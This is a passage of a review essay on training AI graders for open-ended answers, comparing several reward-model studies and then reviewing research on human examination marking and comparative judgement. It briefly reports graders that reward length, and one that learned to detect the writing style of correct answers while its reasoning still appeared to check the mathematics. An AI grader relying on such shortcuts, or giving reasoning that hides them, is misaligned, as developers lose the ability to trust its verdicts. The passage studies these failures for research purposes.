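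RM-Bench's chat questions are also less open-ended than they sound. The worse answer in each pair contains planted factual errors, so a grader can succeed by spotting them. This may explain why CodeScaler improved on chat while S2J's mathematics-only grader got worse at predicting human preferences, which often concern answers with no clear error.

CodeScaler still gives too much credit for length. In one problem, the task is to find the fewest swaps of neighbouring balls that move all the black balls to the right and all the white ones to the left. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a 661-character program that moved the balls to the wrong sides scored 7.53. Among the programs that CodeScaler scored highest in their groups, the wrong ones were 28% longer on average than the correct ones.

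Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code sharpens judgement in general. To show this, they would need to give the same Skywork model equally long extra training on something other than code. The pairs with mismatched programs also complicate the conclusion, because the model learns from them to check whether an answer addresses the question, which is useful in chat and has little to do with whether code works. AceCodeRM, a reward model also built for code but by a different group with different data, scored only 66.7 on chat with 7 billion parameters and 73.7 with 32 billion. So training on code doesn't reliably produce a good judge of chat, but these models differ in too many ways to show how much the starting point matters.

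### JudgeRLVR: practice at judging, tests of answering

Li, Sun and Deng make a much stronger claim in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026). They argue that a right-or-wrong verdict is good to learn from because it treats all correct solutions alike, so a model that learns from it needn't pick up the habits of one subject. They cite JudgeRLVR as a "direct validation", writing that this model, which learned to judge mathematics, "transfers to all other domains".

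Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) don't report this in *JudgeRLVR*. They used judging as preparation for answering and measured only the answers. Hanyu Li is an author of both papers, so the claim may rest on unpublished results.

Duo and colleagues started with 113,000 mathematics problems that had answer keys. Two models each attempted every problem eight times, and the researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to judge these solutions, rewarding it when its verdict agreed with the key. Afterwards they trained it to solve problems in the usual way. They compared this model with one trained only on solving, for the same total number of steps, and with one trained only on judging. The table gives average accuracy at answering questions.

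| Training | Five mathematics tests | Five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Solving only | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 78.1 |

Practice at judging mathematics helped the model answer questions in other fields, while practice at solving mathematics didn't. But a program can mark all the other tests, which cover science, programming, logic puzzles, general knowledge and following precise instructions. The instruction-following test, IFEval, comes closest to an open-ended request, since many different answers can satisfy an instruction about format. Judging practice alone raised the IFEval score from 80.6 to 85.9, but the program that marks it doesn't check whether the answer is good in other respects.

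Li and colleagues' own theory also gives a reason to doubt that correctness training will transfer to questions of quality. They measure how many bits of information a training signal carries about a distinction that matters for the task. If two hotel recommendations are both acceptable, a signal that only marks whether an answer is acceptable is the same for both, so it carries no information about which is better, however many examples the grader sees. Correctness training could help only indirectly, for example by teaching the grader to read more carefully or ignore irrelevant features.

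### CompassJudger-2 and Kimi K2: keys mixed with preferences

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, trained graders for questions with and without answer keys at the same time. The "verifiable rewards" in the paper's full title cover more than answer keys. The grader earns a reward if its choice matches a label, which comes from a key for exam questions but records which answer somebody preferred for many other comparisons.

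Zhang and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write several judgements of each example and kept those that reached the labelled verdict. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on these judgements, adding a loss term that widened the gap in probability between the right verdict and the alternatives. The table compares the trained graders with the untrained Qwen models of the same size.

| Test | What it compares | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
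|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Right and wrong answers | 23.2 → 63.1 | 59.8 → 65.5 |
| RewardBench | Chat, reasoning and safety | 79.7 → 91.0 | 85.6 → 92.6 |
| RMB | Preferences between assistants' answers | 69.0 → 73.9 | 75.0 → 73.0 |
| JudgerBenchV2 | Answers to users' requests | 57.1 → 60.5 | 63.0 → 62.2 |

(The 23.2 is far below the 50 we would expect from guessing, probably because a grader gets credit only if it makes the same choice when the two answers swap places.)

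The larger grader improved on questions where one answer was right and the other wrong, but did slightly worse on the users' requests. That could mean the training didn't transfer, or that the test has little room for improvement. The test treats the majority verdict of three models as correct, and its score also penalises differences in how graders rank the competing models. Qwen3-235B, one of the three, scored only 61.4 against a majority it had helped to form, so even an excellent grader might score no higher.

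A test of the written critiques is more informative. Three models answered open-ended requests, then revised their answers after reading critiques from the smaller CompassJudger-2, and all three improved. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 29.1 to 32.8 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Critiques from another grader, RISE, often made the answers worse. But Zhang and colleagues don't compare CompassJudger-2's critiques with ones from the untrained Qwen model, and they never remove the exam questions from the training data, so we can't say how much the answer keys contributed.

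Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, designed its large model Kimi K2 (2025) partly around the hope that training a grader on checkable problems would improve its judgment of open-ended ones. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report, where no program can check the result. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that this critic first learned from a mix of public and in-house preference data. It then compared pairs of Kimi's answers using written criteria, including clarity and relevance. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept updating the critic using Kimi's attempts at problems with checkable answers, according to a summary of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K2*.

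This could help in two ways. Training on checkable problems might make the critic better at judging reports, or it might only keep the critic from drifting as it and the answers change together. The second is more plausible, though a critic could stay accurate about mathematics while getting worse at judging prose.

Moonshot's headline scores measure the finished model on checkable tasks, such as fixing real software bugs, where it scored 65.8% on one well-known test. They don't show how much the critic gained from its updates on checkable problems. To measure that, Moonshot would have to train a second critic without those updates and compare both critics' choices with people's. Until someone does that, Kimi K2 shows little more than that a leading developer considered the idea worth using.

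### Separating the questions from the reward

Each of these projects changes several things at once. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separately varied which prompts a model was trained on and what earned it a reward. The models in this experiment answer questions, so it provides only indirect evidence about graders.

Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, and used 5,000 prompts, the same learning algorithm and the same number of passes through the data. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from comparing the final answer with a key, or from a reward model that read the whole response and never saw a key. This reward model belongs to the same Skywork family as the model CodeScaler started from. Chat prompts have no key,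 so they were used only with the reward model.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Key | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

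MATH500 is a set of competition problems. The last two columns score open-ended answers by how often a judging model prefers them to answers from older GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length.

The choice of training hardly affects the mathematics scores but greatly affects the open-ended ones. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet the model trained on chat came within a point, in mathematics, of the model trained on mathematics with an answer key. It scored lower on harder competition problems, at 11.7% against 14.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model already contains some knowledge of what correct reasoning looks like. If so, chat training isn't really free of answer keys, because the reward model may have learned from them earlier.

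In the other direction, training on mathematics with an answer key raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Much of this apparent transfer may be the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran until they hit the length limit, and afterward only 3% did.

A repeat of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already act as an assistant, supports this reading. Training on mathematics with an answer key improved its open-ended answers very little, raising its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat using the reward model raised those scores to 35.1 and 45.9.

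Changing the reward wasn't enough either. Replacing the answer key with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with questions from many subjects. Users would care less about the differences between two correct solutions to a competition problem than about those between two explanations of an economic idea, so there is less to learn from the reward model's scores on mathematics. A grader probably needs the same two things, examples that vary in quality and labels that show which are better.

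The order of training matters as well. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained model further on mathematics questions with an answer key, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score held steady. When the extra training used questions from many subjects instead, the model lost less than a point. Developers who fine-tune a general grader on mathematics at the end of its training might want to check for a similar loss.

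Some of the advantage of chat training may reflect the judge's preferences. On AlpacaEval, chat training led mathematics training by 31 points with Qwen2-72B as the judge, but by only 13 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chat training also stayed ahead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. The direction of the result therefore looks reliable, but its size depends on the judge.

### A reference that is one good answer among many

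People can still write a good answer to the Hong Kong question and give it to a grader as a reference, but it no longer works as an answer key. If the reference recommends three hostels in Kowloon, an answer recommending guesthouses on Hong Kong Island may be just as good, though it names none of the same places.

Li and colleagues put a number on how little a reference teaches when a model has to match it. Suppose there are M equally acceptable answers and the model gives each of them equally often. It matches the reference one time in M, so learning whether it matched carries

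$$h(1/M)=\frac1M\log_2 M+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\log_2\frac{M}{M-1}$$

bits of information. For M = 2 this is 1 bit, but for M = 1,000 it is about 0.01. Picking the reference out from the other 999 acceptable answers takes about 10 bits, and none of them help the user. A mathematics key avoids this waste because it contains only the final answer, which every correct solution shares.

In one part of Yin and colleagues' experiment, training a model to copy good answers made it worse. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, an existing collection, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 26.5 to 12.6 and its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 2.6. The conversations may be partly responsible, since they date from 2023 and use different prompts from the chat runs. Still, the results are far below the 79.4 that the reward model achieved with the same number of prompts and no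 reference answers.

A reference helps a grader most as a source of facts. It might list typical prices or mention that a certain district is expensive, and the grader can check any answer against these facts. But the grader may treat everything in the reference as required. In the earlier tests of decision models, Kev-4B was worse at judging whether answers stayed on topic when it had a short reference than when it had none.

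AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard avoid this problem by having the judge pick the better of two answers, a new one and a fixed one from another model such as GPT-4, rather than check whether they match. A response can therefore win even if it is completely different from the fixed answer. But the judge has to determine what "better" means without the standard that an answer key provides in mathematics.

### Written criteria for each question

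A list of criteria can describe what good answers have in common without picking one of them. For the Hong Kong question, the criteria might be that the answer names several places, gives approximate prices and mentions their locations. The grader checks each item, and the reward depends on how many the answer satisfies. In the earlier experiment on health questions, a teacher given such a list helped a model much more than a teacher given a reference answer.

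Li and colleagues used a strict version of this reward to train models to follow instructions. A response earned 1 if the grader judged that it met every criterion, such as staying under 200 words or using bullet points, and 0 otherwise. To test the grader's consistency, they had it score 1,000 responses 16 times each. Its verdicts on every criterion were the same all 16 times for only 24% of the responses. They report that the trained models still generalised well to new kinds of request, but give no figures.

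The 24% is less alarming than it sounds, because occasional inconsistent verdicts could produce it. If each response had five criteria, a grader would make 80 separate verdicts on it over the 16 runs. If each verdict had a little over a 98% chance of coming out the usual way, all 80 would do so only about 24% of the time. In a single run, an answer that deserved full marks would lose its reward about 9% of the time. Random errors like these slow down training but mostly average out. Scoring the same response 16 times doesn't reveal errors that always favour the same kind of answer, and those don't average out.

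Criteria written by people leave things out. Three invented hostels with plausible prices and addresses would satisfy the list above, and a dull answer could satisfy a much longer list. Developers can keep adding criteria, but each addition takes more work and may rule out a good answer that nobody had thought of.

Letting the grader work out its own criteria can be worse. Li and colleagues tried this with a grader that inferred from each conversation what the user wanted, and trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. The responses it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each round, until it rejected nearly everything. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, so a person reading a few might not have noticed the problem. This result comes from a brief account of ongoing work, but it is a good reason to keep some criteria fixed, or to include questions with known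 answers, as Moonshot did.

### Turning an open request into a choice

The other substitute for a key is to show the grader two responses and ask which is better. If somebody has already recorded a preference between them, this question has a checkable answer even though the original request did not. Developers can then train the grader with methods designed for mathematics. CompassJudger-2 learned many of its judgements this way. Before choosing, it had to state what the user wanted, list each response's strengths and weaknesses, and give its reasoning.

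Zhang and colleagues tested how much the extra reward for the right choice added to ordinary fine-tuning. The best version of the reward raised the 7-billion-parameter grader's average over the four tests from 69.9 to 72.1. Most of that gain came from RMB, where the score rose from 68.1 to 73.9. On the users' requests in JudgerBenchV2, it rose only from 60.2 to 60.5. Two other versions of the reward made almost no difference to the average. The baseline had already learned from judgements selected for reaching the right choice, so the gain from the extra reward probably understates how much the right choices help in training.

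The main danger is that a grader can predict the label without judging the responses. Li and colleagues found this by accident in a project on mathematics, code and logic. All their correct solutions came from Gemini, which tends to write long answers, and all the wrong ones came from MiMo, a Xiaomi model that writes shorter ones, so the grader learned to recognise length and style. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. Accuracy began to rise again once they mixed the sources.

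They could diagnose this because they had answer keys for the balanced test. With human preferences, it's harder to know what counts as a shortcut. People may choose a longer answer because it contains more useful information, or because it looks as if it does. Either way, a grader that always picks the longer answer will agree with them fairly often. Developers can check for this by comparing answers of equal length, but they have to suspect length first. They would also have to suspect a confident tone, flattery or neat formatting before they could check for those.

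Zhang and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind by adding a sentence to the instructions saying that users prefer more detailed answers when both responses are correct. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the score of a 32-billion-parameter RISE grader dropped by about 11%, while CompassJudger-2 was less affected. This shows CompassJudger-2's choices are fairly stable when the instructions change, though a grader with a consistent bias would be stable too.

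A choice between two responses also doesn't show whether either is good enough. If both answers to the Hong Kong question recommend hostels that closed years ago, one of them is still chosen as the better answer.

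## Examination markers with and without model answers and mark schemes

Examination boards used written criteria to mark open-ended work long before AI graders existed. In England, pupils take GCSE examinations at 16 and A-levels at 18, and the boards hire outside markers, many of them teachers. AQA, one of the boards, had about 8.5 million scripts to mark in summer 2004, according to *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005). A script is one candidate's answers to one paper. To mark that many scripts consistently, a board needs its hundreds of markers to give the same mark to the same answer, and researchers have spent decades studying what helps them do it.

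### What a mark scheme tells a marker

The Principal Examiner for a paper writes the questions and a draft mark scheme, then finalises the scheme after seeing how candidates answered. The board then trains markers to apply the scheme as the Principal Examiner would, a process called standardisation. Markers usually practise on exemplars, which are real scripts with an official mark, and discuss them at a meeting. Once marking starts, team leaders re-mark samples of each marker's work.

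Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, distinguishes three types of mark scheme. An objective scheme is an ordinary answer key, which gives the only accepted answer, such as a number or the correct multiple-choice option.

A points-based scheme lists the points that earn marks, and the marker has to recognise them in the candidate's wording. For one geography question about why Botswana has a higher death rate than the USA, the scheme lists about eight reasons, including cleaner water in the USA and the greater problem of AIDS in Botswana, and a candidate can earn up to 3 marks.

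A levels-based scheme describes answers of differing quality. For a 5-mark question in A-level Citizenship Studies, "limited citizenship knowledge" earns 1 mark, a "good level" earns 2 or 3, and a "range" of knowledge with accurate understanding earns 4 or 5. The marker chooses the level that fits best, then a mark within it. The scheme may contain no answers, so the marker has criteria but no answer to compare the student's with. Exemplars partly fill this gap, but they differ from model answers because an exemplar may be mediocre work, included to show what earns a mediocre mark.

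### Which questions markers agree on

Bramley studied 1,012 questions from 38 examinations taken in 2006. He compared an ordinary marker's mark with the team leader's mark for the same answer, for about 100 candidates per examination. The table shows how often the two marks were identical, as a percentage.

| Marks available | Objective, observed | Objective, predicted | Points-based, observed | Points-based, predicted |
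|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| 2 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| 4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 89.7 | 87.3 |
| 5 | – | – | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| 6 | – | – | 85.0 | 81.5 |

The predictions come from a very simple model. If each mark is a separate decision on which the two people agree with probability p, they agree on all the decisions in an n-mark question with probability

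$$P_n = p^n.$$

The model fits well, so much of the lower agreement on longer questions may just reflect the number of decisions. Agreement also varies with the type of mark scheme. Markers disagreed on 3.3% of one-mark points-based questions but only 0.6% of objective ones.

Other features had smaller effects. Agreement on one- and two-mark questions was about 4 percentage points lower when the scheme listed more valid points than there were marks. Agreement was about 6 percentage points higher for diagrams and formulas than for answers of two or more sentences. Notes in the scheme on acceptable variations were associated with slightly higher agreement on points-based questions and slightly lower agreement on objective ones. Bramley suggests that a marker scanning quickly for the usual right answer can miss a variation the scheme allows.

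For questions worth 10 marks or more, levels-based schemes had higher agreement than points-based ones. This is only tentative evidence in favour of marking without a key, because the levels-based questions came from only a few subjects and the team leaders could see the first mark, so they may have kept it unless they seriously disagreed. Meadows and Billington cite a 1979 experiment in which the correlation between markers fell from about 0.95 to about 0.85 when the researcher removed earlier marks and comments from the scripts. AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for the examinations regulator, describes a later study with blind second marking in which points-based schemes consistently had the higher agreement.

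Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Features of a Levels-Based Mark Scheme and their Effect on Marking Reliability*, looked for differences among levels-based schemes. The data covered 27,194 double-marked answers to 133 A-level questions. Even with the time of day and the quality of the answer included, the main statistical model explained only about 11% of the variation in how far a marker was from the final mark. These are the estimated effects of some features of the schemes:

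| Feature of the scheme | Effect on distance from the final mark | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every level covers the same number of marks | 0.4 to 0.5 marks closer | Yes (p = 0.09 and 0.31) |
| Descriptions don't mention the content of the particular question | About 0.2 marks closer | Yes (p = 0.28 and 0.52) |
| Highest level comes first | 0.2 to 0.5 marks further away | Yes (p = 0.21 and 0.16) |

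(The two p-values come from a model of all the answers and a model of only those where the marks differed.)

The second row is the most relevant to answer keys. A scheme that lists the expected content for each question is closer to a key than one with general descriptions, but there is no sign that it helped. Pinot de Moira suggests that these schemes are longer and harder to use. In a third model, which predicted whether the marks agreed exactly, schemes with a separate column for each skill raised the odds of agreement by about a third, and this effect was statistically significant. But with 10 features in three models, we would expect about one such result by chance.

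About 95% of the unexplained variation was between individual answers, rather than between questions, markers or examinations. Pinot de Moira concludes that unusual answers are the main obstacle to reliable marking. That may be right, but the 95% also includes any inconsistency in the markers themselves, because the model cannot separate the effect of a puzzling answer from that of a marker's lapse in attention. The study also understates small disagreements, because it counted two marks within a set tolerance as full agreement and used the first as the final mark.

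### Why weak agreement on essays proves little about keys

Markers agree almost perfectly when they have an exact answer to match and much less when they have only descriptions of quality. This difference can't be attributed to the key alone, because questions with exact keys also allow few answers. An essay question differs from a multiple-choice question in the length of the answer, the number of decisions it requires and the variety of answers it allows, as well as in its mark scheme.

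In Bramley's example, a question asks for two types of rock, and the mark scheme accepts any two of igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. The examiner could tighten the scheme by asking for two types other than igneous. There would then be exactly as many acceptable answers as marks, and we would expect agreement between markers to rise. But this also changes the question, and a pupil who knows only igneous and sedimentary rocks would lose a mark.

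Comparisons between whole exam papers have the same problem, because the questions differ as well as the mark schemes. *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement* cites inter-marker correlations of 0.77 in economics and 0.99 in French. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013) found that a greater proportion of markers marked outside the tolerance on exam papers with long answers than on those with short answers.

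Evidence also suggests that some answers are hard to mark whatever the scheme. In *The interrelations of features of questions, mark schemes*, observers attended meetings where senior examiners settled the official marks for 2,025 items from five examinations. The longer and more heatedly the panel argued over a mark, the less the ordinary markers later agreed on it. The panels included some of the people who knew the schemes best, so a lack of guidance is unlikely to explain all of their difficulty. To find out what the guidance contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the questions and answers the same.

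### Withholding exemplars and meetings

Greatorex, Baird and Bell ran two such experiments for AQA and the Cambridge examination board (*'Tools for the trade'*, 2002). In the first, all the markers had the mark scheme for a GCSE English paper. One group also received exemplars from the middle of each level, with the Principal Examiner's reasons for the marks. A second group received exemplars that had only just reached each level, and a third received none.

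The three groups did not differ significantly in their average distance from the Principal Examiner's marks. According to Meadows and Billington, the group without exemplars was the most accurate. The only clear effect was that markers with mid-level exemplars became stricter. They may have mistaken these scripts for the minimum standard. If a level covers 7 to 9 marks and a marker takes a script worth 8 as the weakest that belongs in it, the marker will put scripts worth 7 in the level below.

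The second experiment, with 45 GCSE History markers, tested the standardisation meeting. In one group's meeting, the Principal Examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. In another's, the markers decided by consensus. A third group had no meeting. Each group marked one sample of scripts before this stage and another afterwards. Again, there was no significant difference in how well the markers agreed.

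The 35 markers who answered Greatorex and colleagues' questionnaire rated the meeting 6.25 out of 7 for usefulness, the same as the mark scheme and higher than exemplars (5.40). Those who had marked without a meeting rated it 6.61.

The History markers had 2 to 15 years' experience of marking other papers, and had marked a different paper in the same examination that summer. They may already have known most of what a meeting would have taught them. According to AQA's summary of the research, everyone in the second experiment had both a mark scheme and exemplars. These null results therefore suggest that experienced markers with a scheme can do without some of the extras, but they are not evidence about marking without a scheme.

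### The same words in a better layout

Child, Munro and Benton (2015), in *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features*, changed only the presentation of a levels-based mark scheme for two GCSE English Language questions. They kept the descriptions of the levels and the marks for each. They put key terms in bold, fitted each set of levels on one page and placed the guidance beside it, which cut the document from 16 pages to 10.

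The researchers recruited 20 markers, paired them by past performance, and gave one marker in each pair the original mark scheme and the other the new one. Three dropped out, leaving eight with the original and nine with the new. After a four-hour standardisation meeting, each marker marked the same 150 scripts. The first three rows of the table show reliability, the share of the variation in marks that comes from the scripts rather than from who marked them.

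| Measure | Original layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, reading question (14 marks) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Reliability, writing question (40 marks) | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Reliability, both together | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Average distance from Principal Examiner, reading | 1.7 marks | 2.0 marks |
| Average distance from Principal Examiner, writing | 4.7 marks | 4.3 marks |
| Average distance from Principal Examiner, both together | 5.3 marks | 5.2 marks |

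Reliability improved on the writing question but not on the reading question. Part of the overall improvement came from markers using a wider range of marks, because reliability rises when scripts' marks are more spread out, even if markers disagree by just as much. The overall distance between their marks and the Principal Examiner's hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only eight or nine markers in each group, one or two unusual markers could also have affected the results.

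The new layout could still help candidates. If marks are more spread out, the grade boundaries will probably be further apart, so a disagreement of a given size is less likely to change a grade. But both groups had the same guidance in substance, so the trial measures only the effect of the scheme's design.

### Marking with no scheme at all

A few experiments have removed the mark scheme completely. Meadows and Billington describe one from 1967, in which Follman and Anderson had five groups of five people mark the same ten essays. Four groups used different published rating systems, while each person in the fifth chose their own criteria. The fifth group was very consistent, with a coefficient of 0.95. The lowest coefficient for any group was 0.81.

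Nearly all of these markers were studying to teach English at the same kind of institution, and Follman and Anderson thought that their shared background explained the result. They expected a written scheme to help most when markers have different backgrounds. With ten essays and five people to a group, the exact figures don't mean much, but the experiment does show that people can agree closely without a written standard. (Comparative judgement, which has no mark scheme, relies on this.)

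An experiment in 1939 had a similar result. Cast had 12 examiners mark 40 English essays by four methods, eight weeks apart. Marking each aspect of the writing separately was the most reliable method, but marking by general impression was a close second. More detailed schemes have sometimes made marking worse. In a trial in 2000 on marking 14-year-olds' English papers, the group that had to mark each aspect separately gave lower and more erratic marks than the other groups.

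These experiments mostly measure whether markers agree, but AlphaPlus describes one that tested what markers were rewarding. The researchers prepared two essays, one well written but off topic, the other relevant but full of spelling and grammar errors. Education students and business students marked each essay twice, once with a mark scheme that emphasised relevance and once without it.

The mark scheme lowered marks by about 10 percentage points but did not make the students pay more attention to relevance. The education students preferred the well-written essay with and without the scheme. The business students preferred the relevant essay without the scheme and rated the two about equally with it. None of the students had been trained to use the scheme, and two essays are a very small sample. Still, a scheme can evidently change how strictly people mark without changing which work they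 prefer.

### Psychology examiners and a second set of questions

*Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* (Raikes, Fidler and Gill, 2009) reports an experiment that is the closest human equivalent to training a grader on some questions and using it on others. It involved 24 psychology examiners, none of whom had marked the two A-level papers in the experiment. Twelve had marked other A-level psychology papers, and twelve were new to examining. Half of each group, chosen at random, attended a standardisation meeting, and the other half trained by post and telephone.

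The examiners trained on one set of questions and also marked a second, very similar set on which they received no training:

| Type of question | Trained set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Five questions on cognitive psychology | Five questions on social psychology |
| Essays of a page or two | Two 12-mark questions | Two 12-mark questions from a paper a year apart |

In both sets, four of the short questions were worth 2 marks and one was worth 4.

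The experiment went as follows:

1. Everyone received the questions and mark schemes for both sets, then marked 50 answers to each short question and 25 to each essay question. That came to 600 answers per person.
2. Everyone read written guidance on marking, marked five answers to each question in the trained set, and compared the results with a team leader's marks and explanations.
3. They marked another five answers to each of these questions. Half of the examiners discussed them at the meeting, and the other half opened an envelope containing the team leader's marks and explanations.
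4. They marked ten more answers to each question and discussed the results with a team leader by phone.
5. They marked 600 new answers, divided between the two sets as before. Raikes and colleagues had chosen these to match the first 600 in their original examination marks.

The two team leaders, one for short answers and one for essays, also marked the answers before and after training. The examiners' accuracy was the average distance between their marks and the team leader's. In the charts, each group's average distance stays under half a mark on 2-mark questions, under 1.2 marks on 4-mark questions and under 2.5 marks on the essays.

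| Questions | Trained set after training | Second set after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | More accurate, with a slight advantage for those who attended the meeting | More accurate, with almost no difference between the meeting and remote training |
| 4 marks | Less accurate, especially for new examiners who attended the meeting | More accurate, with a very slight advantage for those who attended the meeting |
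| Essays | More accurate, especially for new examiners who trained remotely | More accurate, especially for those who trained remotely |

So examiners improved on questions for which nobody had received any feedback. Both new and experienced examiners improved, on short answers and on essays. Neither experience nor the meeting made much consistent difference to how much they gained, and the meeting may even have done some harm on the essays.

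The examiners became less accurate on the 4-mark question in the trained set, which suggests that feedback can mislead. Yet they improved on the equivalent question in the second set, which they had never discussed. They had seen only 20 marked answers to the trained question and may have drawn a rule from them that didn't fit the rest, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Raikes and colleagues conclude that the examiners had learned something transferable. This is plausible, but all 24 examiners were trained, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. By the end of the first stage, each had marked 300 answers from the second set, and practice alone might have made them more accurate. In Pinot de Moira's data, markers were about a quarter of a mark closer to the final mark by the end of the marking period, but they also received regular feedback. The written guidance for the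 psychology examiners may also have covered the second set, in which case some of the improvement came from direct instruction.

It is also unclear what improved. Like the AI graders of physics essays, the examiners may have learned how high their marks should be overall without getting better at telling good essays from poor ones. For example, an examiner who had been giving every essay 2 marks too many could fix that on both sets just by becoming stricter. Correlations between the examiners' marks and the team leader's, before and after training, would help to settle this.

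Most importantly, the examiners still had a mark scheme for the second set, a prescriptive one for factual, highly structured essays. In the notation for AI graders, they were g(question, answer, key) throughout. Their skill in applying one scheme carried over to applying another, perhaps including how much benefit of the doubt to give to vague wording. A test of marking without a key would have withheld the scheme for the second set, both before and after training. Ospanov and colleagues ran this kind of test on AI graders of proofs, and without the key, the graders' agreement with experts stayed close to chance.

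Other research suggests that a scheme can replace much of a marker's own expertise. Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) trained 57 people, from graduates with no teaching experience to experienced markers, and had them mark the same 98 pupils' English tests. Teaching experience was unnecessary for most questions, but it made a small difference on the writing tasks and on questions about Shakespeare. In a larger experiment, Meadows and Billington (*The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*) compared 97 GCSE English examiners with trainee teachers and undergraduates, including 82 undergraduates from other subjects. The groups were equally accurate overall, though the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. If students of other subjects can mark English about as accurately as examiners when both have the scheme, accuracy with a scheme is poor evidence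 of how well either group would mark without one.

### When markers agree on the wrong mark

All of these experiments measure accuracy by how close a mark is to a senior examiner's mark. The boards assume that more senior examiners give more trustworthy marks. A mathematics question usually has a correct answer against which others can check the Principal Examiner's mark, but nobody has an independent way to check the Principal Examiner's mark for an essay.

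Markers sometimes agree only because they follow the same convention. In one French question, a woman has sent flowers for her wedding anniversary, or "anniversaire de mariage". The scheme rejects "anniversaire" alone, which is reasonable because it usually means a birthday. It also rejects "anni versaire" written as two words. Markers who follow the scheme will agree that this spelling earns nothing, but another board could decide that the candidate understood the passage and deserved the mark.

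We can separate the two kinds of error with a little algebra. Let t be the mark that answer i deserves, b the error that the scheme leads every marker to make on it, and e the individual error of marker j:

$$m_{ij}=t_i+b_i+e_{ij}.$$

When we subtract one marker's mark from another's, t and b cancel, so agreement depends only on the individual errors and not on faults in the scheme. Suppose b has a standard deviation of 2 marks and e has one of 1, with independent errors. Two markers will typically differ by 1.4 marks, but each will typically be 2.2 marks from the deserved mark. If a tighter scheme halves the individual errors but rejects more good answers that its author hadn't thought of, raising the standard deviation of b to 3, the markers will typically differ by only 0.7 marks, but each will typically be 3.0 marks from the deserved mark.

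In the English Language trial, the ordinary markers may have shared an error. Under both layouts, they gave about 33 or 34 marks on average, while the Principal Examiner gave nearly 37 to the same scripts. Comparing the ordinary markers only with one another would not have revealed this gap. Child and colleagues suggest that the shortened standardisation may explain it, but the figures don't show whether the markers were too strict or the Principal Examiner too generous.

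Shared errors can also come from markers' habits. Meadows and Billington cite Charney's argument that markers who give essays a single overall mark may agree largely because they all respond to handwriting, length, spelling and choice of words. These features are easy to see but are weak evidence of how well someone writes. Using several markers for each script, as some boards did in the 1970s, averages out individual errors but not shared ones. In the first example above, averaging the marks of 100 people would reduce the typical error only from 2.2 marks to 2.0.

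## Comparative judgement: assessing work by comparing pairs, without a mark scheme

A mark scheme can lead every marker to give the same wrong mark, and nobody can list all the good answers to an open-ended question in advance. Comparative judgement doesn't use a mark scheme. A judge reads two scripts, chooses the better one and moves on to another pair. A statistical model then turns many such choices, usually by many judges, into a score for every script.

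The psychologist Louis Thurstone laid the foundations of comparative judgement in 1927, arguing that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge one alone. Most people can tell which of two parcels is heavier, even if they can't accurately guess the weight of either in grams. Comparison also removes the effect of some markers being stricter than others. If a strict marker would give two essays 9 and 11, and a lenient one would give them 12 and 14, both would choose the second essay.

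### From choices to a scale

Each script i gets a score v, and the chance that a judge prefers it to script j depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\exp(v_i-v_j)}{1+\exp(v_i-v_j)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and reward models that learn from people's preferences use the same formula.

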